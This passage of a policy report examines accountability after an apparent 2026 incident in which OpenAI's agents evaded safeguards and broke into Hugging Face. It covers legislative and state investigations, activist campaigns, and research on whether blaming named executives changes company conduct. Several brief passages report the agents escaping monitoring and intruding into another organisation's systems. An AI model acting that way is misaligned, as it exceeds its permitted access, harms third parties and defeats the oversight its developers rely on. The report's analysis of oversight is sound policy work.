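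The members had also asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI of the risk. In October, Casar and 19 other Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Constantin reports that, according to the letter, executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's August answer had not mentioned these warnings.

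Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent their own letters on September 9. Hawley demanded internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions, according to CyberScoop. A letter doesn't legally compel an answer, but Casar's party takes control of the House in January 2027, and its committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas.

### Can the state investigate?

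Attorney General Bonta said in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its technical expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The office was then investigating sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot, and Bonta was also concerned about chatbots that discuss sex or suicide with young people. These cases have identifiable victims, and they compete with the enforcement of safety frameworks for the same staff.

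The Office of Emergency Services also needs technical staff. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues has since joined the office, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that both offices need specialized expertise to judge incidents and catastrophic risks.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that Bonta's office can take on a complicated technical case. But the office began its formal investigation after OpenAI and outside researchers had published long reports on the incident, and finding a breach that nobody has disclosed would be harder.

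AI companies also give money to the campaign groups of the attorneys general who enforce these laws. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon have given more than $2 million to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations since the start of 2025. OpenAI gave $200,000 to the Democratic group and $75,000 to the Republican one, and Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican group. xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic group while it was suing Bonta over a different AI law.

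There is no evidence that these donations bought leniency. Bonta, a Democrat, and Florida's James Uthmeier, a Republican, both sued OpenAI after it donated to their parties' associations. Any influence would be harder to detect in cases that attorneys general decide not to bring.

### Knowing whom to ask

Failing to identify how a decision was made causes the most trouble at the start of an investigation. In their August letter, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, each beginning "All materials relating in any way to". The last category covered materials about any staff who were involved in the events or knew about them. Such a broad demand makes it riskier to destroy evidence, but it can leave investigators with millions of pages and no indication of which one records the decision.

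Blumenthal could ask more precise questions about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because OpenAI had publicly described its role. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Nobody could ask such precise questions about the July decision to restart the tests. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* lists who authorized the restart among the main unanswered questions, along with where staff had sent the first warning in May.

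If a developer's framework requires its head of safety to approve every high-risk test in writing, an investigator can ask for the written approval for a particular test. If none exists, the developer has broken its framework. A developer that promises only "appropriate internal review" can answer the same request by saying that engineers discussed the test informally. The investigator can't easily show that a record is missing, because the framework never required one.

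A subpoena or lawsuit can overcome part of this problem, though California complained that OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public material. Journalists and watchdog groups have no such powers, and shareholders have only limited access to records before they sue. Even a court can't order a company to produce a record it never made, so investigators may have to rely on what employees remember.

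## Whom have public campaigns blamed, and what followed?

Since 2025, campaigners have usually blamed companies, though some have singled out a chief executive. They cannot compel companies to hand over records, so they mostly rely on what a company has published or visibly failed to publish. They have won a few disclosures and many public statements, but it is hard to find a case where a campaign clearly changed how a company builds or releases its models.

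The table covers six cases. The *New Yorker* article was journalism rather than a campaign, but it is included because it affected Sam Altman's reputation.

| Case | Aimed at | Demand | Response | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul pledges, February 2025 | Companies | Keep the pledges | None reported | Four leading developers weakened or dropped promises to pause |
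| Protest and letter over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, June to August 2025 | Google DeepMind, in a letter addressed to its chief executive | Prompt safety reports that name outside testers | Denied a breach, but named testers | One disclosure, no promised timetable |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A meeting; a conditional halt to new models | No early public reply | No change at the time |
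| Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI | Apply the disputed safeguards | Denied a breach, promised clearer wording | Closer monitoring, after the Hugging Face breach |
| *New Yorker* investigation, April 2026 | Sam Altman | None | Altman admitted mistakes and criticized the article | He kept his job; Florida used the article in its lawsuit |
| State legislators' call for a safety pact, September 2026 | All leading developers | An independently verified agreement on pace | Several chief executives backed slowing down | Anthropic delayed one training run; no pact reported |

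### Google's late safety report

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety tests. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently promised such reports to the US government and at international summits. Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model was ready for full launch. But Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

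Google published a short report 22 days after the release. On April 28 it added 17 pages of detailed results and mentioned outside testers, but didn't name them.

PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, called a protest for June 30. In August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. They accused the company, not Hassabis personally, of breaking its Seoul pledge. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) lists their three demands: that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

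At Seoul, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done this, so PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses it of violating only the "spirit" of that promise by publishing late. Companies also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in their assessments. PauseAI calls Google's silence on this an explicit violation, since the company had not answered even when reporters asked directly.

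Google denied any breach, but it gave way on the second point. It told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. It also admitted that the institute had received the model only after the release. In its statements to TIME and Nolan, Google did not accept the proposed timeline or definition of deployment.

The campaign therefore probably led Google to make one disclosure, on the point where its promise was clearest. It did not prompt the April safety reports, which Google published before the protest. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that year, but PauseAI did not focus a campaign on that delay. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

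### Grading the whole industry

When the Seoul pledges came due in February 2025, The Midas Project rated each company's framework and concluded that the industry had fallen short. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The group's executive director, Tyler Johnston, urged every signatory to follow through.

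Any effect of these ratings is hard to separate from that of the pledges, because the companies had already promised to publish frameworks by that date. Most leading developers now have a framework, but many of the promises have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) used outside reviewers to grade companies on safety. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

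xAI shows how little bad publicity may achieve. By late August 2025, TIME reported, the company had released no safety report for Grok 4, a model it had launched in July. A year later the institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same index. Both companies faced the same public grading, so grades alone can't explain why one improved its position and the other lost ground.

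### Hunger strikes outside two offices

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He objected to the company's building a technology that, in his words, its chief executive "acknowledges puts my life at risk", not to a particular broken promise. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that on the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a meeting, and that he intended to continue until Amodei agreed. Anthropic had not publicly responded by mid-September.

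Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. According to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*, he asked Hassabis to promise publicly that the company would release no new frontier models if its rivals made the same promise. This was a fairly modest request, since Google would not have had to stop unless its rivals did too.

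A year later both chief executives publicly supported slowing the industry down. It is hard to credit the strikers for this, because by then AI agents had broken into other companies, more than a thousand employees of AI developers had asked for a way to slow progress, and the models were far more capable.

### The *New Yorker* and Sam Altman

Critics had been attacking Altman's leadership for some time before the *New Yorker* did. In June 2025 the Midas Project and another watchdog group, the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of concerns about Altman and safety failures at the company. Nolan (2025) covered its release in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*.

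The *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reached many more people. It drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Amodei, who both later left to found rival companies. Farrow and Marantz described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). A safety framework was only a small part of the 16,000-word article, which covered possible fraud and national security as well as safety, as Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed in an interview for Lawfare.

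Days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, but nobody was hurt. Altman admitted past mistakes in a blog post responding to the attack, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*. He also mentioned an "incendiary article" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" (TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*).

The public evidence doesn't show that the article prompted the attack. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to court documents, opposed AI and had written about "our impending extinction". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) describes a fear of AI in general. Still, the attack shows that blaming a person carries a danger that fining or suing a company doesn't. It also let Altman shift part of the discussion from his own conduct to that of his critics.

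Altman remained chief executive. The article's most concrete consequence was legal, because Florida relied on it two months later when it sued him personally.

### The call for a safety pact

On September 4, 2026, the legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called on all leading developers to agree on a slower pace. The call came after news that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, and just after OpenAI unveiled Astra, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

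Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. The five signers named no company or executive and assigned "moral responsibility" to the laboratories as a group. They had written the three safety laws, one of which was signed only that summer, yet they conceded that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

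The response was quick. On September 12 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

But the idea was already popular in the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman had also begun to speak of a need to slow down by the end of that month. It found a growing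 consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone, a problem the legislators' proposal tried to solve.

Agreement in principle did not produce a pact. In mid-November, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) wrote of pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". On November 30, Anthropic on its own delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. That voluntary wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's action also falls short of what the legislators requested, because no other company has to do the same.

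Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading afterward. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit the prediction that investors would reject any safety measure that slowed a company down.

### Could campaigns have caused these changes?

Six cases are too few to estimate how well campaigns work, and there is no comparison group of similar lapses without campaigns. The two 22-day delays come closest to one, and they suggest that a company may publish a late report with or without a protest. Campaigners also tend to pick famous companies and conspicuous failures, which journalists, customers and officials would probably have noticed anyway.

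In the summer of 2026, within about two months of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI faced questions from Congress, a demand from 15 attorneys general to preserve evidence, a formal state investigation and a statement signed by its own chief scientist. It had also seen its monitoring fail. Because these events overlapped almost completely, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to any increase in OpenAI's caution afterward.

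Timing can at least rule out some explanations. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August, so the legislators' September statement did not cause that pause. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came before OpenAI began monitoring internal use more closely, but several months and a major security incident separated the two.

The demands also differed greatly in how hard they were to meet. Google could name its testers in a single email, while halting new models might have cost it billions. A company that meets only the first kind of demand may be choosing the easier way to quiet its critics.

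### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to The Next Web. OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

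A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to limit what California would require. Its head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI would have qualified, because it had just announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with a federal agency.

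Public pressure is a plausible reason for OpenAI's change of mind. OpenAI made its request a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach and 11 days after dozens of House members demanded answers about the breach. The proposed rule also closely matches what went wrong. But the breach could have prompted the criticism and also changed the minds of OpenAI's managers directly, by showing them a danger they had underestimated.

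OpenAI gave a different reason for some of its other reversals. On September 9 it endorsed four more California bills, on subjects including AI auditors and children's use of chatbots. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsements came too late to affect the votes, though they could still help persuade Newsom to sign.

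Another explanation is that stricter rules would hurt competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra cost of staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI was familiar with this argument, since Lehane had asked California in the 2025 letter to exempt small developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear".

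The moat argument is incomplete, though, because most of SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers, and Lehane wrote in September that such rules should not apply to start-ups. Unless California extended the new duties to smaller companies, they would mainly burden OpenAI's large rivals, some of which may have had less monitoring in place. OpenAI had already accepted the expense for its own models. Kimura thought the request could serve OpenAI's interests and still be good policy.

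In both years, OpenAI recommended rules that it already met or was preparing to meet, and it wanted a single standard. In 2025 it hoped California would defer to federal and European rules, and in 2026 it hoped the states would converge on rules that Congress could later adopt. The company seems to have changed its mind more about how strict the standard should be than about who should set it.

The reported request also would not fix SB 53's main weaknesses, because it would not raise the maximum penalty, require more precise frameworks, or make companies identify who approves a release. OpenAI made the request only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills. On September 9, Lehane was still calling for a related rule requiring companies to notify organizations their models had broken into, which suggests the legislature had not adopted it.

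### How companies have answered their critics

Companies often reply that the promise didn't apply. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. Nolan reported that in 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on the scope of its own rule. This reply works best when a framework is loosely worded, because campaigners can't ask a judge to settle what the words mean.

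Other companies say little. Anthropic's answer to House members about its own security lapses was "insufficient", Casar (2026) told Amodei in a second letter.

OpenAI responded most aggressively in 2025, when it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit. In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home during dinner. He said OpenAI was requesting his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then trying to get passed.

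Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, so it was reasonable to ask about its ties to him. But messages about a state safety bill had little to do with Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

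Responding to a subpoena requires lawyers, which can be expensive for a small nonprofit even if it hands over nothing. Neither group stopped criticizing OpenAI. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 a few months later, and Encode later helped investigate whether OpenAI was keeping its restructuring promises. Other groups may have kept quiet to avoid a similar demand, but they would have had little reason to say so publicly.

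## Does blaming a named executive work better than blaming the company?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether criticizing a chief executive changes a company's conduct more than criticizing the company does. The strongest evidence that shaming works comes from a study in which regulators named workplaces, not managers. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people are harsher on a wrongdoer they can identify. Britain's banking rules instead assign responsibilities to named people before anything goes wrong.

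### The case for naming a person

A company can't feel ashamed, and its shareholders bear the fines it pays, while the executive who made the decision may lose nothing. A specialist quoted by Global Relay, which sells compliance software, said that boards lose interest when they hear about company fines but listen when regulators could fine or disqualify the directors themselves. This is plausible, but it is one practitioner's opinion, from an industry that profits from such worries.

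A chief executive also has the authority to respond. Dario Amodei could announce in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay its next training run, and few others at the company could.

A named executive finds it harder than a company does to pass the blame to a committee. If critics ask OpenAI why it resumed its hacking tests on July 7, the company can describe its review process. If they ask Sam Altman whether he approved the decision, he can say yes, say no or decline to answer, and the public would learn more from any of these responses than from a description of the process.

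### The case for naming the company

A company's incentives can stay the same after its chief executive is replaced. Boeing replaced Dennis Muilenburg after the two 737 Max crashes. Four years later, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 Max in flight because its bolts were missing. Federal investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight in Boeing's factories. At an AI developer, a new chief executive would face the same competitors and investors as the old one.

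Companies can also use a person as a scapegoat. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the backup driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticized Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly at fault but had no power over the company's safety procedures.

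Outsiders may also accuse the wrong person if they can't see how a company made its decision. Suppose one of six people in a review group hid a bad test result. A critic who picks a member at random will be wrong five times out of six, and one who blames all six will accuse five innocent people. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2025) describes this as society's choice between punishing all of the suspects, some of them or none. Blaming the company avoids that choice, but a penalty on the company still costs shareholders who had no part in the decision.

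### Are people harsher on someone they can identify?

*The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) used an economic game to test whether people punish someone more when that person is identified. Players could keep their money or share it with the group, which benefited everyone. Those who shared could then pay to punish those who hadn't. Some were punishing an identified player and others an unidentified one. They punished identified players more, even though the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person, and their greater anger helped explain the difference.

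Later studies often found the opposite. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* (Blanke and Twardawski) reviews this research, including work by Kogut (2011), Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues (2017), and Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019). The table gives each effect size as Cohen's f, where 0.10 is usually considered small and 0.25 medium.

| Study | Who judged | Offense | Effect of identifying the offender | Size (f) |
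|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein | Victims | Not sharing money | Harsher punishment | 0.26 |
| Kogut, second experiment | Bystanders | Misconduct | Milder punishment | 0.32 |
| Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues | Bystanders | Minor offenses, such as littering | Milder punishment | 0.10 |
| Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir | Bystanders | Alleged sexual harassment | Less support for action against the offender | 0.12 |

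Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the results differ because victims and bystanders judge differently. Victims focus on the harm and get angrier when they can picture the person who caused it. Bystanders think more about why the person did it, and may start to sympathize. This explanation fits the studies, but they were not designed to compare the two groups directly.

If it is right, naming an executive could backfire when a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, because almost everyone who hears about it is a bystander. After an accident, the victims might react more like Small and Loewenstein's players. But these experiments mostly involved strangers, and the public already knows what Altman looks like. They also measured how much people wanted to punish someone, which is little evidence of whether punishment would change a company's behavior.

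Experiments that compare individuals with groups are closer to the choice that campaigners face. In one, reported in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, people were most supportive of punishing an individual wrongdoer, less supportive of punishing a group, and least supportive when the group was loosely connected. This suggests that an individual is an easier target than a company, though a close-knit AI developer may attract more blame than a sprawling conglomerate. The comparison was flawed because the groups contained two offenders, while the individual acted alone. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* calls the wider evidence mixed. For example, court records suggested that judges sentenced lone offenders more harshly than group offenders, but a follow-up experiment on imaginary robberies did not confirm this.

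### What happens when regulators shame companies?

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a small fraction of the workplaces it regulates. In 2009 it adopted a standard rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not make the cutoff public.

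*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this rule as a natural experiment. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, so later differences between their neighbors likely come from the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations, or 1.7 fewer each, according to an earlier draft (Johnson 2017). They also had fewer injuries. In the published paper, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

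These results suggest that the publicity from an SB 53 case could matter more than the $1 million maximum penalty. OSHA's penalties were often far smaller, yet its press releases changed how other companies behaved. But those releases described violations that inspectors had already found, while campaigns over safety frameworks have had no official finding to publicize.

*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. This is probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but their skills are scarce and rival companies want to hire them, so they may have similar leverage. That leverage has limits, since OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

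Another difference is that Johnson studied thousands of workplaces, many of which might not have thought about OSHA until a newspaper reported on a neighboring one. The few leading AI developers already follow each other closely, so the others may learn less from publicity about one of them.

### Do executives lose their jobs or pay?

Executives often lose their jobs when investigators identify them as responsible for fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for misleading financial reports between 1978 and 2006, and found that 93% had left their jobs by the end of the enforcement process. That figure is weak evidence about companies where nobody has identified the person responsible. Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999) sampled companies accused of fraud rather than individuals held responsible for it, and found little evidence that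 the companies' senior managers left more often than those at similar companies.

Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2006) found a larger effect among companies that had to correct their published accounts. Within two years, 60% had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of similar companies. Kamiya and colleagues (2018) found that companies tended to cut the chief executive's bonus as a share of total pay after a successful cyberattack.

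These findings may not carry over well to AI developers. Misleading financial accounts hurt investors, so boards have a financial reason to remove the people responsible. Skipping a safety test, however, may make investors richer. Some AI chief executives are also unusually hard to remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within five days, after nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave.

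### Whom do people blame when nobody is named?

People tend to credit or blame a company's leader for its results even without evidence of what the leader did. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich (1985) called this "the romance of leadership" and found that it was strongest when a company did extremely well or extremely badly. After an AI disaster, people are therefore likely to blame the chief executive by default, whoever made the decisions that led to it.

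After the Hugging Face breach, for example, leaving the decision-maker unnamed didn't keep Altman out of Florida's request for an injunction.

Delegating a decision may protect a chief executive better than leaving it unclear who made it. In a 2012 experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, a player could divide money unfairly or let another player decide. When the second player chose the unfair division, people mostly punished that player and were much more lenient toward the one who had delegated. If this experiment is a good guide, Altman would escape some blame by using his power under the Preparedness Framework to designate someone else to decide, but only if the public knew he had done so.

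People can also blame the AI. In experiments published in 2024, the psychologist Minjoo Joo described AI systems that had been involved in real wrongdoing. Participants blamed an AI more and the company less when the description included humanlike details, such as a name and a hobby. A company could also be blamed less if people think of an escaped agent as a "rogue" with a will of its own. California explicitly rejected this explanation when it sued OpenAI.

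Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated system shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the system for the crash. At an AI developer, blame might similarly fall on the employee who was monitoring a test when agents escaped, even if executives had decided how many people would monitor it.

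Default blame is also vague. Critics can say that Altman is responsible for OpenAI's culture, but without records they can't say that he approved a particular test. He can therefore respond with a general promise to do better.

### The legal risk of naming someone

Falsely accusing a person of breaking a safety commitment can lead to a defamation suit, though American law makes such suits hard for famous people to win. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The court later extended this rule to public figures, who almost certainly include the heads of leading AI developers.

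A little-known member of a review group would probably count as a private figure. In most states, that person would only have to show that the speaker was careless about the truth. Accusing a chief executive is therefore legally safer than accusing the employee who may have made the decision.

A critic can truthfully write that "OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and Altman runs OpenAI," but would need evidence to write that "Altman personally approved the tests." Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to fight, although California lets defendants ask for early dismissal of suits over speech on public issues and recover their legal fees if they win.

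English law protects critics less. It has no equivalent of the actual malice rule, and critics who rely on the truth of a statement have to prove it. Anyone who sues must show serious harm to their reputation, but a business must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss. For campaigners in London, where Google DeepMind is based, accusing the company is therefore usually safer than accusing its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

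### Threats and violence

Blaming an individual can also put that person in danger. Someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. In June, police were looking for a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel and who they thought might have been an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). The suspect had not been convicted when he appeared in court in July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

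In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a street in New York. One attack can't show how often public criticism leads to violence, but the possible harm is severe.

Campaigners can reduce these risks by asking a named person to act but not accusing them of wrongdoing, as PauseAI did in its letter to Hassabis. The demand then goes to someone who can meet it, and campaigners don't have to guess who made the original decision.

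### Naming people in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial companies.

Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the larger companies must also keep a map showing how these fit together. Regulators approve people for the most senior jobs. If the company breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that part of the business. To hold that manager liable, it must prove that they failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the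 regime began.

The regime has produced few cases. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened 34 investigations in the regime's first four and a half years but completed only one successful enforcement action, according to Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. In that case, the FCA and the Bank of England's regulatory arm jointly fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine was for Staley's own conduct, not for failing to supervise others.

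A later case is more relevant to AI. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for the move. An AI executive who approved a risky test based on someone else's assurances could face a similar accusation under similar rules.

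A small number of cases could mean that managers are behaving better, or that regulators find the rules hard to enforce. Critics quoted in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* doubted that the regime was deterring anyone, because the FCA closed so many investigations without action. The evidence for a benefit is mainly opinion. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the companies surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior, but they were answering their own regulator. The Bank of England's *PS12/26* (2026) likewise says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial companies safer. Neither source shows what would have happened without the regime.

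Britain is now making the regime less burdensome. The FCA's *PS26/6* changes several rules, including those on statements of responsibilities and responsibility maps. A bill would also remove some of the more prescriptive requirements from the law, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill was before the House of Lords. But the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* promises to keep individual accountability, so even a government that wants lighter regulation sees some value in it.

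A similar rule could require each AI developer to tell the state who is responsible for approving high-risk tests. Under such a rule, California could have started by asking that person, after the Hugging Face breach, what they knew on June 27 and July 7. To reduce the risk of harassment, the state could keep the name confidential until it had evidence of wrongdoing.

The rule would be weaker for AI than it is in banking, for two reasons. British regulators can refuse to approve a senior manager or ban one from the industry, because financial companies need permission to operate. No American state has comparable power over AI executives. Bank managers are also responsible for complying with rules that regulators wrote, while AI developers mostly write their own. If a developer's framework is loosely worded, the state could know which executive was responsible but be unable to identify a clear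 breach.
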